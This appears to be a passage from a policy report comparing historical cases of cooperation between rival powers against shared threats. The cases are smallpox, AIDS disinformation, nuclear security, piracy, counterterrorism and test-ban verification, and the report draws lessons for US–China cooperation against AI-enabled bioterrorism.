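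The order was also narrower than the headlines suggested. CounterVortex's *ETIM dropped from US 'terrorist' list* points out that the order removed ETIM from a list that governs immigration, and that ETIM had never been on the better-known list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. The UN listing stayed in force. Campaign For Uyghurs' *CFU Welcomes Revocation of the ETIM Designation* (2020) praised Pompeo for removing a pretext for genocide, while Beijing condemned the decision.

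China complains that Washington judges terrorists by whom they threaten. On the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei told the Security Council that some countries were applying "selective counterterrorism measures and double standards", according to Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026). He named ETIM and Islamic State among the groups waiting to recover their strength. The complaint has some merit. Washington listed ETIM when it wanted Chinese support and delisted it when relations were bad, and it published little evidence either time. But inconsistency over one small group is not an answer to the American objection to the camps, most of whose inmates were not accused of belonging to ETIM or of any violence.

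### What each side gave the other

Al-Qaeda had attacked Americans and shown little interest in China. Kan dates the al-Qaeda network's first apparent threat against China to July 2009, after deadly riots in Urumqi. ETIM wanted to end Chinese rule in Xinjiang and had little quarrel with the United States. So the two governments were mostly trading support against separate enemies, both of which they called terrorists.

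The lack of an agreed definition of terrorism made it easier for the United States and China to strike a deal. On 28 September 2001 the Security Council required every state to make terrorism a serious crime but did not define it, so both countries could vote for the measure with conviction. Once Washington and the UN had listed one Uyghur group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), as terrorist, Beijing could describe other Uyghurs as its members, ask foreign governments to return them and present police action at home as part of a world campaign. In 2009 it called the remaining Uyghur detainees at Guantánamo ETIM suspects, after an American court had found the evidence against one Uyghur detainee, Huzaifa Parhat, inadequate.

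Uyghur and human rights groups argue that the 2002 listing helped China justify repression. This is convincing, but the case that the listing caused the repression is weaker, because China had already carried out mass arrests and public sentencing rallies in Xinjiang in the 1990s, and the mass detentions began 15 years after the listing. Beijing would probably have built the camps without the listing, with somewhat more damage to its diplomatic relations.

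Concern about relative gains doesn't explain the American change of heart well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's information is worth 4 units to the United States, and that Washington puts the harm at 6 if China uses American information against peaceful dissidents. The American gain V is then −2, so in Grieco's formula the United States should refuse even if k is zero and China gains nothing, because China's use of the help makes the deal an absolute loss for the United States.

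### The same problem with AI

Governments still agree on the word "terrorism". The Security Council's statement on the 2026 anniversary expressed deep concern about terrorists' use of new technologies and urged states to cooperate against it (Xinhua, *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks*, 2026). A month earlier, Sun had told the Council that terrorists were using AI for recruitment, financing and attacks. He wanted rules to stop all of the "three forces", which include ethnic separatism, from exploiting such technology to "spread and infiltrate" (Xinhua, *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism*, 2026).

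An American AI company might treat a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen as misuse. Chinese authorities would too, but they might also treat a request to translate a pamphlet on Uyghur independence as misuse. China's 2023 rules for generative AI already forbid content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. If the two governments act on current proposals to share data on people who misuse AI, an American company could give Beijing a dissident's name, or receive the name of a dissident labelled as a terrorist.

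Bioterrorism leaves less room for this than terrorism in general, because a government can describe the danger without describing a person's politics. Both countries could agree on a list of pathogens, or on which laboratory steps an AI model should not explain. The difficulty returns when they share the names of suspects. An account flagged for questions about anthrax may belong to a terrorist, a student or a journalist, and an American official who receives only a name and an accusation from China cannot tell which. Requiring the original evidence would help, since the tribunal that judged Parhat lacked it. But that evidence would also reveal more about the sender's surveillance methods, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to disclose.

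### What one failed case can prove

This case shows that rivals can stop cooperating even after declaring the same enemy. It doesn't show how often disputes over definitions end cooperation, or even that the dispute over defining terrorism was the main cause here. By 2018 the United States and China were also quarrelling over trade, technology and the South China Sea. Official work at the nuclear security centre near Beijing faded in the same years without any comparable dispute over definitions, so worsening relations may explain both declines.

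The timing still suggests that the definition of terrorism mattered. Taylor rejected China's description of the Uyghur movement in December 2001, when relations were improving, and the dispute over the Guantánamo detainees began within three years. The port agreements of 2003 and 2005 went ahead during that dispute. Radiation detectors pick up radioactive material regardless of its owner's politics, so the two governments could use them without agreeing on who was a terrorist. Comparing the port agreements with the failure is more informative than the failure alone, but the comparison rests on two agreements and provides little evidence of how well the equipment worked.

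Kan names no plot that shared intelligence stopped, but governments usually keep such successes secret. The exchanges may have saved lives in both countries or produced little beyond meetings.

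## Which conditions the successes share: comparing the cases

A government that wants a rival's help against bioterrorists would like to know which features of the smallpox campaign it must copy. A single case can't settle that, because every feature of a success looks as if it helped. Comparing cases can at least rule some features out, since a feature missing from one success can't have been essential to that success.

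### Nine candidate conditions

Participants, historians and theorists have together suggested about nine conditions for cooperation between rivals. Most are vague enough that a determined reader could find them in any success, so each needs a test that two people could apply to the same records and get the same result.

| Condition | A case meets it if |
|---|---|
| Danger both sides fear | Each government was already spending money or changing its rules to protect its own people |
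| Agreed definition | Officials of both countries, shown the same patient, container or suspect, would agree on whether it counted |
| Neutral third body | An organisation that neither rival controlled set standards, kept records or gave legal permission |
| Insulated experts | Technical staff could carry on routine work without asking politicians for fresh approval |
| Leaders' backing | The heads of both governments publicly endorsed the joint work |
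| Money from one side | One rival paid most of the other's costs |
| Equal capability | Each rival could have done its share without the other's money or skills |
| Little military leakage | Neither government complained that the other was learning military secrets from the work |
| Countable results | Both sides could count the danger itself shrinking, and not only meetings or courses |

### AIDS, a case that failed at first

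Rivals began working together in all five cases discussed so far, so AIDS in the 1980s is a useful contrast. AIDS resembled smallpox in several ways, but the Soviet Union at first blamed the United States for it.

In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the Soviet Union had set up for propaganda, printed a letter attributed to an anonymous American scientist. The letter claimed that the AIDS virus came from Pentagon weapons experiments, according to the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987). *Disinformation squared*, a scholarly study of the affair, concludes that the KGB, the Soviet security service, was involved by that month. In September 1985 the KGB told allied intelligence services that it wanted "to create a favorable opinion for us abroad" by blaming AIDS on secret American research, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation "Denver,"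 the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. A month later a Moscow weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, repeated the claim, citing *Patriot* without mentioning that the source was an anonymous letter more than two years old.

Jacob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, claimed that researchers at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, had made the virus in 1977 by combining a sheep virus with a human leukaemia virus. The State Department replied that nobody had cloned either virus before 1983.

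Leading Soviet scientists rejected the story too. Viktor Zhdanov, who had proposed smallpox eradication in 1958, was by then the country's top AIDS expert. When a reporter asked him in June 1986 whether the Americans had developed the virus, he called the question ridiculous and added, "Perhaps it was the Martians." Soviet media still repeated the story at least 32 times in the first half of 1987.

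The campaign had aims unrelated to health. The State Department thought Moscow wanted to build pressure against American bases abroad and to counter American reports that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Those reports were correct, as Yeltsin later acknowledged.

During 1987 the Soviet government became more worried about AIDS at home. By August it had registered 130 infections, 19 of them in Soviet citizens, and on 13 August the Politburo approved closer international cooperation against the disease. Two weeks later the US State Department told American embassies in a cable, *AIDS Disinformation* (1987), that Soviet propagandists were still blaming the United States for AIDS while Soviet health officials were looking for foreign research partners.

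American officials used the Soviet interest in research as leverage. According to the educational website Hi-story Lessons, a senior official of the US Information Agency threatened to suspend cooperation on AIDS research unless the stories stopped, and the Soviet side promised to stop them. This happened at a meeting on scientific exchanges that summer. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) reports that Secretary of State George Shultz confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about the campaign on 23 October, and that Moscow then began to back away from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scientists Decry AIDS Charges* reported that the physicist Roald Sagdeyev told reporters the same month that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had never been involved in the accusations. The story was still circulating in December, when American officials showed Gorbachev examples at the Washington summit.

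The following month, McSweegan reported in *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS* that officials of the two countries' scientific academies were about to meet in Moscow. Their agenda included possible joint research on immunology and vaccines.

The evidence that the campaign held up joint research is indirect, consisting of an American threat to suspend cooperation and talks on new research held after Moscow backed down. No published record names a project that either side cancelled because of the campaign. It is also unclear why Moscow backed down, since American pressure, the spread of the virus in the Soviet Union and Gorbachev's wish for better relations coincided in 1987.

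### The cases side by side

The entries below for AIDS cover 1983 to 1987, before the two academies met. The last two rows give the outcomes.

| | Smallpox | Nunn–Lugar | US–China nuclear security | Piracy | Counterterrorism | AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger both sides fear | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Agreed definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutral third body | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
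| Insulated experts | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Leaders' backing | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Money from one side | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Equal capability | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Little military leakage | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Countable results | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Danger shrank* | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Yes, for a decade | Unknown | No |
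| *Work lasted as long as the danger* | Yes | No | No | Yes, as far as is known | No | Barely began |

Several entries are debatable. Russia gets "partly" for fearing the theft of its nuclear material because it spent little of its own money on preventing it in the 1990s, though it had little to spend. China gets "partly" because its specialists took nuclear terrorism seriously only as the Beijing Olympics approached. The two governments feared terrorism after 2001, but mostly from different groups. Smallpox gets "yes" for leakage because neither government complained during the campaign, although the Soviet army was secretly developing the virus as a weapon.

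### What the danger's decline required

The danger shrank in the smallpox and piracy cases, and probably in the Nunn–Lugar case. Four conditions can't have been essential to reducing it, because each seems to have been absent from at least one of these cases. Nunn–Lugar had no neutral third body, and Russia could not have done its share alone. No American or Chinese leader is known to have publicly committed to joint patrols against piracy. In the smallpox and piracy cases, neither rival paid for the other's part.

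An agreed definition is the only condition that all three successes fully met. It was not enough, because doctors in Moscow and Atlanta also agreed on what AIDS was, yet the superpowers spent the first years of the epidemic quarrelling. The AIDS case also had a neutral third body, the WHO, and countable results in the case numbers it collected. In May 1987 the WHO held a meeting, with Soviet experts present, that reaffirmed the virus's natural origin. Zhdanov gave scientific advice on AIDS, as he had on smallpox. The smallpox success therefore cannot be explained by the WHO and agreement among scientists alone.

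AIDS is a hard test of whether cooperation reduces a danger, because in the 1980s there was no vaccine to deliver, whereas smallpox had a vaccine from the eighteenth century. Some of the difference between the two outcomes therefore comes from the diseases themselves and would have remained even if the KGB had not spread disinformation about AIDS.

### What made the work last

Only the smallpox campaign and the piracy patrols lasted as long as the danger did. Both had shared fear, an agreed definition, insulated experts, equal capability and countable results. But the nuclear security work also had an agreed definition, counterterrorism had equal capability, and cooperation on AIDS had countable results, and all three lapsed. Only shared fear and insulated experts were fully present in both lasting cases and, as far as anyone knows, in none of the others.

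Shared fear is a less convincing condition than the table suggests. If the table included COVID-19, Jones's counterexample, shared fear would no longer separate the cases where cooperation lasted from those where it didn't.

Insulation may be partly a result of low political stakes. Leaders in both superpowers left the smallpox experts alone because the campaign was cheap and hard to use as leverage, and a convoy timetable mattered too little for ministers to bother with. If politicians insulate only the work they don't care about, declaring a programme insulated will not protect it once it becomes important, and American and Chinese leaders already care a great deal about AI.

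American funding helped start Nunn–Lugar, but neither of the lasting cases relied on one side paying the other. Russia accepted American inspections along with the money, and gave up both once it could pay for the work itself. A partner that joins because it needs money has less reason to stay when it grows richer.

Joint work did not clearly improve relations in any of the six cases, so comparing them cannot show which conditions help cooperation improve relations. In both disease cases, a political thaw came before the cooperation, under Khrushchev for smallpox and under Gorbachev for AIDS.

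### What the comparative studies recommend

Jones, whose survey also covers climate change and financial crises, found that rivals readily agree on general frameworks but then disagree about particular cases. He adds that the more closely a danger is tied to territorial disputes, the more the powers treat it as a contest. The dispute over ETIM fits both observations. The United States and China agreed to fight terrorism but disagreed about Uyghurs, some of whom wanted independence for their homeland.

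Jones illustrates how his arms-control approach might work for disease with an idea from Thomas Wright and Colin Kahl. Under their proposal, states would report outbreaks through the WHO, and a coalition of states could close its borders to any country that appeared to be hiding one.

The historian Melvyn Leffler is more hopeful in *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry* (2023). He finds that American presidents from Truman to Reagan cooperated with Moscow because it served American interests, often because they could not afford the alternative. Nixon, for instance, sought limits on missiles when he believed Congress would not pay for more. Leffler regards cooperation as an indispensable part of national security policy.

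Leffler also argues that cooperation can help a country win. In his account, détente gave the United States time to recover from Vietnam and from unrest at home, while Western loans and trade made the communist governments of Eastern Europe dependent on the West. This may encourage readers in Washington, but a Chinese official could reasonably take it as a warning. If Leffler is right, the United States gained more than its rival, which Grieco would expect to make the rival refuse to cooperate.

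Most of Leffler's examples concern nuclear war, a danger that each superpower posed to the other, so they are better evidence about arms control than about common threats. He does include the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and says that Kennedy's main purpose in the 1963 test ban was to delay China's bomb. He also notes that Nixon and Kissinger attached little importance to the treaty banning biological weapons.

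McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, took more care to include failures. He compared three attempts at nuclear cooperation from the early Cold War:

- In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could fly over the other's territory to check that it was not preparing an attack. Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later.
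- In 1958 the superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause held for nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.
- Between 1964 and 1966 they settled how far NATO allies could share in American nuclear weapons. West Germany got no independent nuclear force, and the agreement opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

McDonnell concluded that cooperation is more likely to begin and last when officials don't think relative gains are at stake, when they take a long-term view, and when cheating is hard to hide. These factors closely match the arguments of Grieco, Axelrod and Keohane, but they support those arguments only weakly, because McDonnell used international relations theory to design the study and had only three cases.

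McDonnell advises keeping the number of countries small, whereas Jones expects Europe, India and Japan to demand a say in any rules that affect them. The smallpox campaign supports Jones, since 31 countries still had the disease in 1967 and the United States and the Soviet Union could not have vaccinated their people just by reaching a deal with each other. The NATO agreement supports McDonnell. Which of them is right probably depends on whether the two rivals can deal with the danger alone.

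### Whether to separate the issues

McDonnell also advises negotiators to keep cooperation separate from other disputes. Jones thinks this can work between competitors but is much harder between outright enemies. In either case, he adds, domestic critics may wreck it. Leffler describes presidents who instead linked issues to gain leverage. Nixon hoped that trade would give him influence over Moscow, but those hopes faded, partly because Senator Henry Jackson tied trade to the emigration of Soviet Jews.

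Linking the issues seems to have helped in 1987, when Washington threatened to withhold cooperation on AIDS research unless Moscow stopped spreading lies about AIDS. Jackson had instead offered Moscow trade in exchange for changing how it treated its own citizens. Linkage may work better when the dispute is about the shared danger itself, which would explain the different results, but there is only one example of each kind.

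### The theory's predictions

In theory, rivals should cooperate most readily against a danger that threatens both about equally. The AIDS case supports this, since Soviet interest in joint research grew as infections rose at home. The Red Sea case does too, since China was less threatened by the Houthis than the Americans were and held back from joining them. But smallpox threatened both superpowers about equally in 1958, and the Americans still waited seven years to cooperate.

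The prediction that cooperation would end when one side suspected the other of gaining military knowledge came true for the US–China laboratory exchanges but not for the piracy patrols. The United States could bar Chinese visitors from its laboratories, but it could not bar China from the Gulf of Aden. The prediction that lopsided projects would end first has one good example, in Russia, where work on missiles stopped in 2013 and work on guarding civilian material continued for another eighteen months.

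Another prediction, that cooperation weakens when partners expect it to end soon, found little support in these cases. The two arrangements that lasted began with the shortest commitments. Moscow promised smallpox vaccine one year at a time, and China at first planned a single year of patrols. Nunn–Lugar had a seven-year agreement, and its expiry date gave Russia an easy occasion to leave. The related prediction, that partners need to see each other's contributions, fits the cases better. Independent laboratories tested the Soviet vaccine and any ship's captain could see a convoy, but Americans never saw how China guarded its military stocks.

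The theory's predictions were least accurate for weakest-link problems. It predicted that work on them would survive hostility better than pooled effort, but both nuclear security programmes lapsed while the naval patrols, which pooled effort, continued. A likely explanation is where the work took place. The weakest links in nuclear security were inside Russia and China, so strengthening them meant letting foreigners into sensitive sites. Smallpox teams worked mostly in third countries, and the navies operated on the high seas.

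The other studies are a fairer test of this explanation, because it did not come from their cases. Open Skies, which would have required the superpowers to allow flights over their own territory, failed at once, while the successful bargain over NATO concerned West Germany. Of the twelve Cold War agreements that Leffler lists, four cover Antarctica, outer space, the seabed and the high seas, which belong to neither superpower. His list also includes a clear exception, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors into bases in both countries and stayed in force until 2019. That treaty gave both sides access, whereas Nunn–Lugar gave it only to the Americans.

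Most of the work against AI-enabled bioterrorism would take place on the rivals' own territory, where their AI companies, DNA manufacturers and biological laboratories are. Engineers can limit what an inspector learns. In 2000 American laboratories showed a Russian delegation a device at Los Alamos that examined a container and gave only yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether it held weapons-grade plutonium. McDonnell recommends checks of this sort, intrusive enough to catch cheating without becoming spying, though no treaty has used the Los Alamos device.

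### How little six cases can prove

Nine yes-or-no conditions can combine in 512 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Suppose none of the conditions had any effect, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. A given condition would then have a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in both lasting cases and in none of the other four. The chance that at least one of the nine would fit this pattern by luck is 1 − (63/64)⁹, or about 13 percent.

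Two conditions, shared fear and insulated experts, fit the outcomes perfectly, and the chance of two or more perfect fits by luck is under 1 percent. That low probability is weak evidence, because nobody could fill in the table without knowing the outcomes. Both fits are also fragile. Shared fear would no longer fit if Russia's fear of theft were changed from "partly" to "yes". Insulation would no longer fit if there were evidence that counterterrorism officials worked freely with each other, which secret files might well contain. The conditions are not independent either, since a government that fears a danger is more likely to leave its experts alone.

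Adding cases helps only if they involve rivals. The satellite network INTELSAT and the public contest that chose the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2000 are therefore less useful here, though writers on AI sometimes cite them as models of cooperation on sensitive technology. The Soviet bloc ran its own satellite system, and the entries in the encryption contest came from the United States and countries friendly to it.

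Even with AIDS included, the sample leans towards dangers that rivals eventually faced together. The most useful cases to add would be dangers that both sides feared but never tried to address jointly. India's and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programmes come close, but such cases leave few records, because officials who never negotiate don't sign agreements or write memoirs about negotiations.

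## Whether technical cooperation built wider trust

If cooperation against one danger led rivals to trust each other about others, a modest American–Chinese project on AI and pathogens would have benefits beyond preventing attacks. Scholars call it spillover when cooperation in one field changes trust or agreement in others. None of the six cases clearly improved relations as a whole, but a smaller effect might still show up in a treaty or a visit that would not otherwise have happened.

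People use the word "trust" for several things. Personal trust is one person's confidence in another, such as a physicist's belief that a foreign colleague reports data honestly. Working procedures are agreed instruments, records and rules that let people work together even if they suspect each other. Strategic trust is a government's expectation that its rival will not exploit it when the stakes are high.

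### Why cooperation might spread

David Mitrany argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that governments should hand practical tasks such as transport and disease control to international agencies, and that the habit of sharing them would make war less likely. This idea, called functionalism, seems to fit Western Europe, where a 1951 pact on coal and steel grew into the European Union. But those countries also shared an enemy and an American protector, so their experience is weak evidence that cooperation builds trust between rivals.

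Peter Haas, writing around 1990, put more weight on experts. His "epistemic communities" are networks of specialists who agree on what causes a problem and what would solve it. They have most influence when ministers are unsure what to do and when specialists gain government posts. He found that the Mediterranean countries that most strongly backed a pollution clean-up were those where ecologists had gained influence inside the government.

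Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, starts from distrust instead. He argues that a state can reassure a rival by making a sacrifice that a hostile state would not be willing to make. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a version of his model in which two states interact twice, first over a minor issue and then over an important one. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its partner. Either type loses 1 if its partner exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates.

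Suppose that each state sees only a 20 percent chance that the other is benign. At full stakes a benign state refuses to cooperate, because it expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 from cooperating and 0.2 from refusing. A smaller first meeting, worth a fraction *a* of the second, can separate the two types:

- A benign state that cooperates first expects −0.4*a* now and 0.4 later. Refusing brings it 0.2*a* now and nothing later. It therefore cooperates if *a* is below about 0.67.
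- A hostile state that cheats at once expects 0.4*a* and nothing later. If it pretends to be benign, it expects −0.6*a* now and 0.4 later. It therefore stops pretending once *a* is above 0.4.

Between 0.4 and 0.67, only a benign state cooperates at the first meeting, so cooperating proves that a state is benign. If each state thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other is benign, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25.

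When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, cooperation at moderate stakes built the most trust, as Kydd predicted. But players cooperated much less often than his model implies. Low initial trust made cooperation rarer, although Kydd argued that benign states could always find a suitable signal. The shrinking range of suitable stakes may help explain this, since it leaves distrustful players little room for misjudgment. The experiment supports Kydd's mechanism but can't show how strongly it affects governments.

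Kydd's theory implies that medical projects are unlikely to build strategic trust. A hostile government gives up almost nothing by sharing cancer data, so sharing it reveals almost nothing about that government's plans.

### Did the political thaw come first?

Sceptics argue that leaders first decide to improve relations, and that scientific exchanges follow because they are an easy way to show it. The American–Soviet record mostly supports them. The National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) traces the first exchange agreement, signed in January 1958, to talks held in 1955, when relations were briefly improving. The science and health agreements of 1972 came out of a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Nine months after Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, the two governments announced 13 new exchange agreements, according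 to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S, Soviets OK Cultural Exchanges* (1986).

China provides the best evidence that scientific exchange can also improve political relations. The US National Academy of Sciences tried from 1963 to revive contact with Chinese scientists but got almost nowhere until Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. About five delegations a year then travelled each way. In 1978 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, proposed joint work in fields from farming to space. The number of exchanges tripled that year, and the two countries opened full diplomatic relations in January 1979. Hecker cites the historian Pete Millwood, who argues that the exchanges were a catalyst for this step.

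Millwood's argument is plausible, but officials on both sides were deliberately using science, partly to counterbalance the Soviet Union. Nixon's visit made the exchanges possible, and the exchanges may have hastened the next political step.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each superpower measured the other's nuclear tests. This was arms control rather than cooperation against a common threat, but it allows a closer check on whether technical cooperation built wider trust, because a treaty depended on its outcome.

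Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve it for 16 years.

American officials said they could not measure Soviet nuclear tests accurately enough. Seismologists estimated a test's power from the waves it sent through the earth (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves, so an explosion of the same size in Soviet Kazakhstan looks bigger. In 1965, the Nevada formula gave a reading of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, where waves also travel well. The United States corrected Soviet readings by only about half as much as the data suggested, and from 1981 it repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

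Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and work out how powerful the explosion was from how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Moscow had objected that Americans so close to a bomb would spy, but it had dropped the objection by the time the two sides agreed on the experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

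Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and quoted an American as saying that the United States had never before seen Soviet yields or geological data.

CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The American reading was 11 to 16 percent higher, well within the 30 percent error that officials claimed for CORRTEX. So a reading above the limit did not prove cheating, even with the method Washington preferred.

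The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, and ratification followed in December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to ratification. *Joint Verification Experiment*, a Center for Nonproliferation Studies page on Hecker's laboratory project, also credits the scientists with making ratification possible, but it calls the experiment a product of the thaw under Gorbachev.

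Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay on disputes within Washington. Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Reagan and George H. W. Bush opposed a total ban and insisted on settling the 150-kiloton limit first. Soon after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, one of Reagan's officials wrote that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a total ban, so time spent on it delayed such a ban.

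The two accounts are compatible. The experiment gave the governments tested procedures for the treaty's new protocols and removed an objection that American officials had largely created themselves. It may also have changed an official judgement. The Bush administration's February 1990 report to Congress no longer alleged "likely" violations and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. But the Berlin Wall had fallen three months earlier, so American officials had other reasons to soften their language.

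Private scientists had meanwhile gone further than their governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Members of Congress proposed 12 government stations the next year, but the White House refused. An American university consortium then made its own agreement with the Academy, and by 1993 it had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union. These stations showed that foreign instruments could work there, but the Soviet willingness to host them was not new. Moscow had accepted an American station in 1979, and Washington withdrew its offer after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

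### What survived Afghanistan

The United States and the Soviet Union had done much more joint work by the time of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. They signed 11 agreements on science and technology between 1972 and 1974. The health agreement began with cancer, heart disease and environmental health, according to Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science*. Scientists exchanged visits at a high rate for most of the decade, but this did not prevent the invasion, and the American response affected the exchanges too.

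Washington cut funding for the exchanges in 1980. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology lapse. It ended talks on renewing the transport agreement after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. According to State Department papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, activity under the agreements still in force had fallen below 20 percent of its 1979 level. But American participation fell much more in some fields than in others.

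| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | What happened to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed in 1983 |
| Health and artificial hearts | 54% | Extended to 1987 |
| Transport | 50% | Renewal talks ended in 1983 |
| Environment | 45% | Extended to 1987 |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force, but without high-level meetings |
| Science and technology | 11% | Expired in July 1982 |
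| World oceans | 5% | Extended to 1984 |
| Energy | 0% | Expired in June 1982 |

Health research continued partly because some of it was already under way. American and Soviet doctors were following 1,648 heart patients, about a third of them in the Soviet Union, to compare treatments. They chose patients by the same criteria and sent results twice a year to a centre in Seattle. When specialists from the two countries read the same heart images separately, they largely agreed. The doctors were still pooling data in 1982.

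Procedures alone could not sustain the programme for long. State Department officials warned that several health projects would finish within three years and that nobody would start new ones without clear direction from the administration. A ban on high-level contacts had also left the environmental agreement without an American co-chairman.

Relative gains do not explain which agreements Washington dropped. The State Department thought the space agreement was one of the few that clearly favoured the United States, yet Washington let it expire to punish Moscow over Poland. Even a housing project had military value, since an American participant used what he learned from joint work on concrete to win a contract to build MX missile bases.

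Critics thought the imbalance favoured Moscow instead. The Heritage Foundation complained in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* that Soviet scientists visited American research centres to learn about technology for weapons, while Moscow sent ballet troupes and art in return. American intelligence agencies reviewed the projects under the 1972–74 agreements and rarely found that they posed this risk, but the agencies did not review every student and scholar.

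Ten years of joint work did not end this suspicion. Stec reports in *U.S., Soviets Explore New Basic Science Pact* that when the two sides discussed replacing the science agreement in the late 1980s, the Americans offered only basic research, while Moscow at first wanted to return to the 1972 terms, which included access to applied science. Yungblud (2022) concludes in *The Way to the Rubicon* that the treaties of 1972–74 shaped how the superpowers competed but did not guarantee that their systems would grow closer.

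### Trust between weapons scientists

*Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection edited by Hecker, offers the strongest testimony that cooperation built trust. It includes accounts by more than 100 people who took part in joint work between American and Russian weapons laboratories. The title comes from Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister of atomic energy, who said nuclear dangers were so interconnected that the two countries were "doomed to work on these things together".

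Bunn's review of the collection, *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), describes how one contact led to another. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team at the Nevada test, invited American weapons scientists to the Soviet Union's secret laboratory cities in 1990. Hecker struggled to get permission for closer contact until he persuaded Energy Secretary James Watkins in December 1991. The laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992. Their scientists first worked together on basic physics, such as very strong magnetic fields, and moved on to guarding nuclear material once they knew each other.

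Official work on guarding the material had been moving at what Bunn calls a "glacial pace". In 1994 the laboratories broke through by installing modern security and accounting systems in a few buildings. Comparing the two efforts is useful because both faced the same Russian secrecy at the same time. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to trust, since the laboratories also had expertise and interesting science to offer, and Russian institutes badly needed money.

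Some officials came to share this trust. Mikhailov became Russia's first minister of atomic energy and protected his scientists' work with the Americans, much as Haas's theory would predict. Roth's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2016) reports that Admiral Vladimir Kuroyedov, the head of the Russian navy, took a large personal risk by letting American laboratory staff into warhead storage sites. The Russians insisted on secrecy, so the Americans told nobody outside their own programme, even in Washington, what they were doing there.

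That secrecy protected the work but also limited the spread of trust, because officials and legislators could not learn from successes they never heard about. Bunn writes that most officials in both capitals later forgot the lessons of the 1990s. When Russia ended most of the security work in 2014, the scientists could not prevent it. The following year, Hecker's two Russian co-editors told him that political circumstances "would no longer allow" them to publish a single book together. They planned a separate Russian edition.

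### How good the evidence is for each kind of trust

There is good evidence that the work built personal trust. Russians and Americans describe that trust in similar terms, and some of them took risks because of it, though people who disliked the work had less reason to write for Hecker's collection. Some ties also survived the official break. In 2018 scientists in Snezhinsk, one of the secret cities, congratulated their American colleagues on the 30th anniversary of the Joint Verification Experiment. Research on other groups also supports the idea that contact helps. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined more than 500 studies and found that contact between groups usually reduces prejudice, but most of those studies dealt with ordinary people, not officials whose job is to be suspicious.

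The evidence for working procedures is better still, because procedures leave records that outsiders can check, such as seismic readings and patient files. Procedures also depend less on particular people. If American and Chinese specialists agreed on how to test an AI model or report an outbreak, their successors could use the method without being friends, though only while both governments allowed it.

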